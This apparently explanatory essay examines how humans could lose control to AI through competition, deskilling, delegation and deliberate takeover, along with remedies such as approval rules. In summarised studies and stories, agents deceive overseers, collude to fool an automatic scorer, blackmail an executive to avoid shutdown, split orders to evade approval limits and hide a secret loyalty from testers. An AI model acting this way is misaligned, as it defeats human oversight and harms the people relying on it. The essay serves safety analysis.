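AI companies face a version of the same problem when they decide how carefully to develop their own models. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards the company would need as its models became more dangerous. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise on 24 February 2026.

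Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

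The announcement from Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons. First, tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed the danger thresholds, so it was hard to persuade others to act. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a longer laboratory study also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had reported that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

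An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported.

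Anthropic's new policy says that a situation in which it pauses and a rival overtakes it "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The equivalent in the two-firm example would be the wholesaler dismissing its reviewers because it expected its rival to do the same. Competition can therefore weaken a commitment before any firm has lost a customer.

The case is evidence about safety commitments in a race, and only indirectly about removing people from decisions, because people at Anthropic made the change deliberately and had time to think about it. Anthropic's stated reasons may also be incomplete, since it had an obvious commercial interest in not pausing. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

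Competition had also helped spread the original policy. Within months of its publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Anthropic says such frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic met its requirements for the level of safeguards it reached in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. Rivals seem willing to copy one another's precautions when the cost is low.

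Anthropic also kept its promise to try to follow the industry recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix on competitors. The same strategy could keep both wholesalers reviewing their contracts. Its weakness in both cases is that a company has to know what its rivals are doing. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which helps others check on the company, but its rivals would have to be equally open before the promise could take effect.

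### Do human owners stay in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, argues that the paper's economic argument fails because people will still own the companies when AI does the work. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if they did earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily, or competition between easily copied workers might drive their pay down to the cost of running them. Human owners could then spend their money on whatever they liked, and companies would have to supply it.

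This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose their wealth, but it offers little comfort to people who own nothing. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-held shares. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this and expects power to become concentrated among a few people. It guesses that extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals, is about ten times as likely as a future in which everyone loses power even though AI systems do what their developers intend.

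Owners can also keep their income and lose their say, like the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this might happen to a board. A company adopts AI because the AI makes better decisions, and the company does well. Years later the directors try to overrule the AI, and the share price collapses because investors know that the AI's strategy was better. The directors could still insist, but each time they would lose money and might lose their seats.

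If an AI system runs a company as its owners would want, they may be wise to let it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to a wiser and less selfish AI system could be a grave mistake. But the owners need to be able to tell whether the system still serves them. A board that overrules its AI only when profits fall has no way to notice when profits are rising in ways the owners would hate.

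The notes contain an objection to this scenario: the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and states would have little reason to compete their way into powerlessness if a truthful, superintelligent assistant was warning them about it. They have plenty to lose, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. This seems right about a small group that wants to hear the truth. But the notes also contain an attempt at the best case for the other side, in which around 20 leading developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers who prefer flattering AI systems. These customers buy assistants that play down long-term risks, and they treat warnings from more truthful ones as insults. Few people would then take good advice, even though it was available.

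A related proposal is to give everyone an AI representative that is loyal only to them. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks this would help but not be enough, because companies and states would have representatives too. A person suing a large corporation today faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are still limited by human abilities. With AI, the person might have a cheap model while the corporation pays for the best one and runs it for as long as it likes. A corporation's agents can also share information and follow one plan, whereas millions of personal agents would each serve a different client.

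Loyal advisers wouldn't stop a race either. The wholesaler's adviser would recommend dropping review, because that adds $3 million whatever the rival does, and the rival's adviser would recommend the same. The advisers might do better by negotiating a binding agreement between the firms, but someone would have to enforce it. Kulveit concludes that people need institutions that protect their influence, especially a state committed to empowering its citizens. But according to the original argument, the state needs its citizens less and less, so this answer is most convincing if citizens secure the state's commitment early.

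### Consumers and culture

Owners and voters can defend their interests only if they know what those interests are, and culture shapes what people want. Until now, a culture that left its members unable to work or raise children has tended to die out or change. If AI did the work, a harmful culture could last much longer. AI could also produce most of the films, news and conversation that people consume, which would be too much for human editors to review.

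*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still be the audience. If they have most of the money, they decide which culture sells. Those who choose badly will visibly suffer, and others will copy the people who flourish. People do learn from each other this way, as when they give up an app after seeing what it does to a friend. But this is slow, and it depends on people recognising flourishing without help from the culture that is changing them. Kulveit objects to nearly all purely economic solutions on these grounds, because they take people's preferences as given and ignore where they come from.

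### People who refuse

Disempowerment on this scale would make many people angry. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for leaving this out. Both scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse, such as money buying influence that brings in more money. They give little weight to feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, protests, new parties and changes in public opinion, and the people in them are mostly passive.

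People have often resisted technology that threatened their work. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to produce its own opponents, as well as a bloc of supporters who depend on it for jobs or companionship. Many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Human influence is also unlikely to decline in the same way everywhere, because the European Union has stronger protection for workers and the Chinese government controls its companies more tightly.

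Fear of a future change can also affect whether it happens. For example, people can vote against AI before it takes over most jobs. Jedlička calls this possibility a "social singularity", meaning a break in social development that happens because people expect a technological singularity. A forecast of disempowerment could therefore prove wrong because people acted on it.

This criticism weakens the claim that disempowerment is the natural result of present trends, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power and that people could still lose control permanently. Hollywood's screenwriters did win limits on how studios could use AI, after striking for nearly five months in 2023. But they won because the studios needed scripts, and a strike wouldn't put the same pressure on a studio that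 could make popular films without writers.

Resistance therefore works best early, while institutions still need the people who resist, but it may seem unnecessary then because most people have lost little. A country that is more cautious than others can show them a better approach, or it can fall behind and abandon its caution, as the wholesaler would if its rival dropped review.

### Losing the ability to go back

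Everything so far could be reversible. Voters can raise a tax again and firms can rehire reviewers, as long as people still know how to do the work.

Doctors may lose some of that knowledge quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors, all of them experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

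A drop of six percentage points in three months is worrying, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. The researchers compared different patients at different times, and the doctors' workload may have changed. They also didn't test whether the doctors' detection rate would recover after a period without AI.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to handle the controls was mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without the map display and working out which instrument had failed. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a manager who has relied on AI for years may still be able to follow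 the steps for approving a contract but struggle to judge whether it is a good one.

People can also be slow to notice a change in their own performance. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Models have improved enormously since, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps now, but it is still a reason to measure people's skills instead of asking them whether they have kept them.

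Rohde is more concerned about people who never acquire the skills. When AI output looks good, a firm stops hiring trainees, and for years nothing seems to go wrong because experienced staff catch the mistakes. Rohde calls the result "capability debt". The paper brings together other research and doesn't measure how much skill firms have lost. Still, simple arithmetic shows how the problem could stay hidden.

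Suppose the wholesaler has 60 expert buyers, two of whom retire each year, and it takes ten years to train a new one. The firm stops hiring. After 20 years it still has 20 experts, enough to handle emergencies, so nothing looks wrong. But the last of them will retire in year 30, so the firm has to start training replacements by year 20. If it waits until year 22, it will spend two years without any expert buyers, and later trainees will have nobody experienced to learn from. AI tutors might shorten the training, but the firm would then depend on AI to rebuild its human expertise.

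For humanity as a whole, Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes the moment when people die from the earlier moment when they no longer have a realistic way to avoid it. The post quotes the AI researcher Davidad, who thought human extinction was 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control might be only one to five. These are guesses, and nobody knows how to recognise such a moment. If it exists, people could pass it while their lives were still comfortable.

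Some systems can't work without computers. Many modern fighter jets are unstable by design, and no pilot could keep one in the air without software making constant corrections. Other systems lose their manual fallback gradually. In 2020, when the pandemic overwhelmed New Jersey's unemployment office, the governor asked the public for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that the state's old computers still used. People had written those programs, and the state could still find others who understood them. But if AI agents write and revise a bank's software for twenty years, it may be software that no person has ever understood.

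In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the electricity grid's control systems. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. They could take back control because the switches still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. A more modern grid might have taken longer to recover. Keeping old switches and trained engineers costs money every year and usually brings no benefit, so a company under competitive pressure is likely to cut them.

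Gradual disempowerment may be easier to reverse because it is slow. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can respond to a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it far better than they do now, and that millions of AI systems could help them fix it. If those systems are trustworthy enough to make progress on the problem, they may become more trustworthy with each improvement. Countries and professions that adopt AI more slowly would keep skills that others could relearn from them, which makes a worldwide and permanent loss less likely than a local one.

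Skills and switches are not enough if competition pushed people out. Once both wholesalers have dropped review, each makes $8 million a year. If only one brings its reviewers back, its profit falls to $5 million. Even with a full purchasing department in reserve and every legal right to use it, that wholesaler would still need its rival to reinstate its reviewers at the same time.

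## Would the shift be deliberate or emergent?

Neither wholesaler in that example set out to remove people from its decisions. An unplanned transfer of decisions that results from many separate choices is called an emergent shift. Many researchers worry more about deliberate shifts. AI systems might seize control against the will of the people who held it, which is called a takeover, or some people might use AI to take control from everyone else.

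A deliberate shift and an emergent one can look the same from outside. For example, the wholesaler's purchasing agent might ask its manager about 40 orders a week in March and about four a week in June, while the orders still look normal.

The agent may be avoiding the manager. It scored better in training when nobody intervened, so it has begun to split large orders into smaller ones that fall below the approval limit.

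The shift may instead have been deliberate, if the operations director got tired of waiting for the manager and raised the limit from $10,000 to $100,000.

The shift could also emerge from people acting reasonably, without any of them deciding that an AI agent should stop asking questions. Suppose a manager often fails to answer the agent, so a programmer tells it not to repeat any type of question that has gone unanswered. The manager notices fewer questions and assumes that the agent has improved. The finance department assumes that the manager is still checking the agent's work.

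An AI system intends an outcome, in the sense relevant here, if it chooses actions because they lead to that outcome and would choose different ones if those stopped working. This doesn't require feelings or consciousness. The agent that splits orders intends to avoid the manager if it would look for another way around the limit once the firm banned splitting. People's intentions can be mixed. The operations director wanted faster orders and could foresee that the manager would lose influence, but may not have wanted that for its own sake.

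### What people could lose

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss:

- domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't
- incapacitation: people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example by getting food and shelter and forming friendships
- disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation

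People could suffer one of these without the others. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans are disenfranchised but not incapacitated, because they keep most of the Earth's resources and live well while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy without consulting them.

AI systems could also become much more powerful without people losing anything. For example, a researcher who cures cancer can get rich while helping patients live longer. Bales thinks people are much more likely to lose out if AI systems have broad goals, such as making as much money as possible forever, than if they have narrow ones, such as advising on a single share trade within the next minute. A system with a broad goal can always use more resources and has a reason to prevent even minor interference.

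Domination would require a fairly specific balance of abilities between AI systems and people. A system too weak to overpower people couldn't dominate them, and one that neither needed their work nor was threatened by their resistance would have little reason to. Force would also have to work better for the system than trade. Bales considers the existing arguments for the most radical forms of disempowerment speculative.

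Bales's paper is about takeover, but the list is useful for the other routes too. Active domination requires an agent, whether an AI system or a human dictator, while incapacitation and disenfranchisement do not. Bales notes that many systems with narrow goals could together strip people of resources, as a plague of locusts strips a field, without any single system aiming to do so. The paper leaves this possibility for others to explore.

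### How Alex comes to want control

In the first half of Cotra's story about the company Magma and its model Alex, people stop judging Alex's individual steps and start rewarding results. Nobody means any harm at that stage, but Alex takes over in the second half.

*Without specific countermeasures* argues that while the company Magma is firmly in control, its AI model Alex gets the most reward by doing good work, appearing safe, and misleading people in the few cases where that scores higher. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Magma then puts Alex's copies to work on computer chips, robots and AI itself. Their discoveries let Magma run more and better copies, which make the next discoveries sooner. Cotra compares Magma's researchers to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022.

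Alex now has the option, which it lacked in the laboratory, of taking control of its rewards. As long as people set the rewards, Alex can't always get the maximum, because training works only if better results score higher than worse ones. If Alex controlled the rewards, it could set them all to the maximum and stop anyone from changing them back.

Suppose Alex averages 80% of the maximum reward by cooperating, would get 100% after a successful takeover, and would get nothing after a failed one. An attempt has a higher expected reward than cooperating if its chance of success is above 80%. If Magma punishes failed attempts with a score of minus 100%, the threshold rises to 90%. The punishment makes Alex wait for a better opportunity, but doesn't remove the reason to look for one. Cotra thinks a company that caught an early attempt and gave it a large negative reward would probably teach its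 model to be more patient, and would see fewer warning signs afterwards.

Alex might not care about reward at all. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but left them wanting companionship, money and prestige. Training might similarly leave Alex with a mixture of drives that nobody chose. Cotra argues that almost any long-term aim would still be easier to achieve if Magma couldn't retrain Alex. Alex might sincerely want to help people. But even a benevolent Alex would have had to play the training game to keep its score up, so Magma couldn't tell from its behaviour in the laboratory which kind of Alex it had built.

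Given the scenario's assumptions, Cotra thought takeover more likely than not. The inference from scoring well to having long-term aims most needs support. A model can learn many habits that score well without wanting anything beyond the current task, and an agent that cares only about that task has nothing to gain by seizing a data centre. Bales also treats whether AI systems will develop broad goals as an open empirical question.

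### What tests and incidents show

AI agents have already pursued aims that their users didn't want, and have sometimes hidden that they were doing so. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a pilot study of whether agents inside AI companies might start operating without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The list can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has counted the occasions when they could have misbehaved but didn't.

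Many of the most striking results come from invented situations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models from several developers a job at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive who planned to shut them down was having an affair. Several models tried to blackmail the executive in most trials.

A reasonable objection is that such tests are contrived. The researchers left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction may just be continuing the story. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared this kind of research to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into memorable anecdotes. Contrived tests can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is to try blackmail once deployed.

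The objection is weaker against the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. It began during a test of hacking ability, but the testers neither planned nor wanted it. Cotra helped METR and Redwood Research investigate, and describes the findings in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. Most of them were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that it wouldn't catch them cheating. They had seemed to be looking for the answers to their tests, but they already had a way to get those.

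Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others, which is evidence against the reassuring idea that each agent wants only a good score for itself. Cotra feels the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover. She also thinks by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company.

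But Cotra acknowledges that these agents weren't pursuing a long-term plan. One reader of the post suggested a simpler explanation, that they were trying very hard to complete a task and secrecy helped. The evidence fits that explanation at least as well as it fits a desire for power. That isn't very reassuring, because in Cotra's story an agent that wants only a high score also ends up seeking power to get one.

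### People who remove other people

Some people argue openly for taking humans out of decisions. Paul Cheek teaches entrepreneurship at MIT's business school and co-founded an institute for AI-driven companies. In *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks* (2026), a book extract, he predicts that companies will fall behind if they keep people involved in decisions that a machine "could have made yesterday".

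Cheek's main example is a car that brakes by itself before the driver has seen the danger. Cheek says the same logic would be terrifying for nuclear weapons, and that firms should keep people making decisions where delegating to AI could do real harm. But for prices, delivery routes and customers' questions, Cheek sees the time people spend arranging meetings and reaching agreement as only a bottleneck. Cheek expects firms to be slower at first, because checking an agent's work takes longer than doing it, and expects the winners to be those that persist until they trust the agent to act alone.

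The braking example is persuasive because everyone in the car wants the same thing. When a firm sets prices, its sales staff and its accountants may want different things, and one of them may object in the meeting that Cheek would cut. Still, Cheek recommends delegating openly, so the owners know what they have handed over and can take it back while they still have the staff. If thousands of firms follow the advice, their combined choices could reduce human influence, even though neither Cheek nor the firms wanted that.

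A leader could also secretly cut people out of decisions in order to gain power. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, where AI systems do most of the research and security monitoring by July 2027. The chief executive, who fears the government will take over the company, has private access to a model that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. The model makes the company's other AI systems secretly loyal to the chief executive. A few employees grant the necessary permissions because they think they are helping to investigate spies.

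Later models inherit this loyalty from the models that build them. The government sets up an oversight committee to vote on what the AI should do, but by then the AI is working for the chief executive. Eventually the chief executive resembles a shogun, the military ruler of old Japan, and the president resembles the emperor, with full formal authority but almost no real power.

This plan needs very few people. A coup normally requires officers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse or tell someone. At OpenBrain, AI systems do those people's work fast enough to finish before the government's oversight begins.

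The story assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they want but can't reliably check which goals the systems have. AI Futures Project admits that these assumptions are hard to reconcile, since a company that can't check a system's goals can hardly know that it has instilled the right ones. The story also needs one company to be far ahead of its rivals and its head to want power. Members of the project have made personal guesses, ranging from 2% to 20%, of the chance that a chief executive becomes dictator through AI if AI systems don't take over first.

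### Teams in which nobody is responsible

A group of AI agents can produce bad results that none of them seems to be pursuing. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

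The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 of them, which costs (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

In the teams, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and no more than about 5 for the two least capable.

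The second task was to write a program that recommends news articles, when the most popular articles were mostly false. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. Testing one agent or one task is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the agents' transcripts from the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Each coder was responsible for writing its own part of the program, not for the patients. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, an idea that comes from studies of bystanders who each leave it to somebody else to help.

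On average, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap shrank to 4 points when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. Those behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap.

Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. Putting one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change anybody's code, raised the teams' average score by 26 points. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements brought the gain to 32 points. The coder in charge ran on the same model as the others. If that model had deliberately put patients at risk to save money, giving one copy more authority would have been a poor remedy, so this result supports the explanation that nobody intended the harm.

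The study has limits. Earlier work had already found gaps on these tasks, the two goals were designed to be incompatible, and all the models came from Anthropic. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. It is usually good for an AI agent to keep to its assigned work, since an agent that freely rewrites other people's work can be dangerous too.

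### One agent for each person

All the agents in those teams had the same task. In real life, agents will often work for different people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 scenarios where people had to share a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a common program, a clinic's appointments, or a group order or booking. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, with teams in which each person had their own agent.

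The table gives results for two Anthropic models when the agents could message one another. The first two rows show the share of the best possible value that the group achieved. The clinic row covers scenarios where the facts arrived over several calls. It shows how often the clinic both gave an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the displaced patient.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent each | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
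|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic appointments | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The reasons varied. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. With group orders, the problem was often timing. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of completed orders, but had the message in view in only 47% to 67%. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured 73% of the requests, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without it.

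In the computing scenarios, agents running on OpenAI's models and on Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. But runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so open conflict doesn't explain why the groups did badly.

These experiments don't show that everyone can lose while every agent serves its user well, because many of the agents served their own users badly. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on relevant information from any caller raised the Opus 5 teams' success across all scenarios from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. Relying on a coordinator also gives one system control over everyone's decisions, a drawback the scores don't measure.

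### Institutions that attend only to emergencies

Governments can neglect important matters without anyone choosing to. One way this happens is policy myopia, the habit of responding to visible crises while ignoring slower problems that matter more. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that AI would make this neglect much worse.

In this argument, the shift happens in three stages. First, AI systems that select information to attract attention put dramatic events first, and human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive. Institutions then move their experts from long-term planning to emergencies, until they can no longer plan without AI. Finally, the AI systems keep applying the values people gave them decades earlier, and nobody has the expertise or standing to change them.

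Suppose a ministry has 20 people working on long-term risks. In each crisis, ministers borrow five of them, and four come back. After ten crises only ten are left, although the ministers had a good reason for each loan.

In Sahoo's simulation of the process, human capacity fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people had formal ways to contest decisions and important problems were guaranteed some attention. These figures follow from equations that Sahoo chose, so they aren't a forecast. Sahoo also underrates how institutions learn from crises. After the floods of 1953, the Netherlands spent decades building sea defences, and after the financial crisis of 2008, many countries set up bodies to watch for the next crisis. But those disasters were impossible to miss, whereas a slow loss of influence might never produce an event that makes people ask what went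 wrong.

### Would a truthful AI prevent an emergent shift?

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction, although no single person or AI system is the cause. In these stories, automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from anyone outside the group. It isn't obvious why this would happen if each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, since the shareholders presumably want to live.

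*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly predicts that truthful AI systems will warn people in time. But loyal advisers wouldn't have stopped the two wholesalers from dropping review, and a warning can achieve even less when many parties are involved. Suppose 100 firms each spend $100,000 a year training people who could run purchasing without AI. If they all stopped, nobody could step in when the AI systems failed, and each firm would lose an average of $200,000 a year. Each firm that stops contributes a hundredth of that loss, or $2,000 a year for every firm. A firm that stops alone therefore saves $100,000 a year and loses $2,000.

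A truthful adviser would tell the owner that the firm will be $98,000 better off if it stops training people, but that each firm will be $100,000 worse off if they all stop. The owner would understand the danger and still have no financial reason to be the only one who keeps training people.

With only two firms, each would bear half of the harm it caused, or $100,000, and would gain nothing by stopping. With 30 parties, each would bear less than $7,000. So even a few dozen well-informed leaders in control of AI would need an agreement as well as a warning.

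The answer also depends on whom the AI is supposed to serve. An assistant that cares about everyone, not only its user, might refuse to help the firm stop training people, and the user would then have less control over it. Customers may well prefer a more obedient assistant.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that fairly trustworthy AI systems will help make their successors more trustworthy. If those systems sabotaged that work, the problem would be their intent after all.

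But the notes also allow for a middle case, in which AI systems do whatever scores well, neither helping people nor hiding things from them. People would probably notice the problem and could work on it, though they might decide they didn't want truthful AI. An emergent shift is most plausible in this middle case, or where many parties each gain by ignoring a true warning. Truthful AI would still make a difference in the second situation, because people who carry on after a clear warning can't say they didn't foresee the result.

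### Telling the routes apart

The wholesaler could investigate its purchasing agent by changing one thing at a time. It could have somebody answer the agent's questions within a minute. If the agent then starts asking again, it probably stopped because answers were slow. The wholesaler could also test copies of the agent in a setting where avoiding the manager saves no time and earns no extra profit or reward. If the copies still avoid the manager, they are probably pursuing something else. The wholesaler could also check who changed the approval limit and whether the agent's choices favour anyone in particular.

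| What the firm checks | If the AI intends it | If a person intends it | If nobody intends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | the agent disguises what it does | somebody has changed the settings or the logs | the records are complete, but nobody reads them |
| Effect of quick answers | the agent finds other ways to avoid asking | little, because the limit stays high | the agent asks more often |
| Effect of ending the owner's gain | the agent carries on | it continues if the person responsible still gains | people fix it once they notice |
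| Effect of putting someone in charge | the agent works around them | they meet resistance from a colleague | the behaviour soon improves |

None of these signs is conclusive. Suppose an agent's own aims explain 5% of such cases, and agents conceal their actions in 60% of those cases and 10% of the others. Then the agent's own aims explain only 24% of the cases with concealment (0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.095)). Agents may also hide their actions for reasons that have little to do with human control. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 7% of the transcripts contained disguised actions, but the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

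An AI system as patient as Alex would behave well whenever it suspected a test, so good test results can't rule out such a system. Logs alone often can't show why an agent did something. Investigators have a better chance of finding out if they can vary the conditions and look at how developers trained the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

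### How one route can lead to another

An emergent shift can make a deliberate one easier. If nobody at the wholesaler reads the purchasing agent's records any more, an agent with its own aims can pursue them unnoticed, and so can a dishonest director.

Cotra's account of how something like the Hugging Face attack might lead to a takeover relies on ordinary delegation. A hidden group of agents inside an AI company would recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect the group. Meanwhile, the company would hand the agents more and more of its work, and governments and armies might come to depend on them. People would already have given the agents most of what they needed before the agents seized anything by force.

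A human seizure of power could also become an AI takeover. OpenBrain's chief executive can't inspect the goals of the AI systems that claim to be loyal. According to the AI Futures Project, a chief executive using loyal AI looks basically the same from outside as one being used by an AI system that will later turn on them. The project suggests that this risk might deter some people from trying to seize power.

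Competition can protect a plot that is already under way. In the OpenBrain story, the heads of rival companies suspect that the AI has a hidden loyalty, and the government lets them test it. The AI passes because it is capable enough to deceive the testers. The rivals still don't trust it, but the government keeps using it because officials can't imagine giving up their most powerful AI during a race with China.

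## How people can govern systems faster than themselves

The officials in the OpenBrain story could have switched the AI off, but they believed this would lose them the race with China. People have more choice before they depend on a fast system. They can write rules for it in advance, install automatic stops, make it wait, or let an outside authority halt it, none of which requires anyone to think as fast as the system.

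### Rules in advance, with questions for people

A manager who can't review 10,000 orders a day can still decide which orders AI agents may place on their own. Software then holds every other order until a person approves or rejects it. Firms already manage employees this way, with spending limits and lists of approved suppliers. This takes little of the manager's time, because one decision covers a whole class of orders.

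The rules also have to settle whose instruction counts when people and machines disagree. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the airliner's crew to descend. Seconds later, the airliner's collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb, while the cargo plane's system instructed its pilots to descend. The Russian crew obeyed the controller, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Investigators found that the rules for such conflicts were incomplete and partly contradictory. Pilots must now follow the collision-avoidance system even when a controller contradicts it. People kept control of the general decision by choosing in advance to give a machine priority in one narrow situation where they would be too slow.

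An AI agent may know best which cases the rules need to cover. It can safely draft the rules if a person has time to read the draft, but it shouldn't be able to put them into force. In the slow boss's company, the deputy raised its own spending limit while the boss was asleep. Luuk recommends separation of duties, so that whoever requests an action can't also approve it. He also advises developers to keep models in an advisory role by default and require explicit approval before a model can act alone.

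No list of rules covers everything, so the firm has to choose what the agents do in cases nobody foresaw. If they must wait for a person's answer, and 2% of the 10,000 daily decisions fall outside the rules, they will ask 200 questions a day. Answering those takes two and a half overseers, at 80 reviews each per day. If every answer becomes a new rule and the number of questions halves each month, one overseer can handle them after two months. If the firm instead lets the agents act in unforeseen cases, it needs no overseers for them, but it may not learn about a bad action until after it has done damage.

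Rules can also go out of date before anyone reviews them. If a firm reviews its rules once a year and its agents work 50 times as fast as people, the agents do 50 years' worth of work between reviews. The firm could give every permission an expiry date, so that an agent would stop and ask when its permission lapsed. People would have more questions to answer, but a forgotten rule would delay work rather than cause serious harm.

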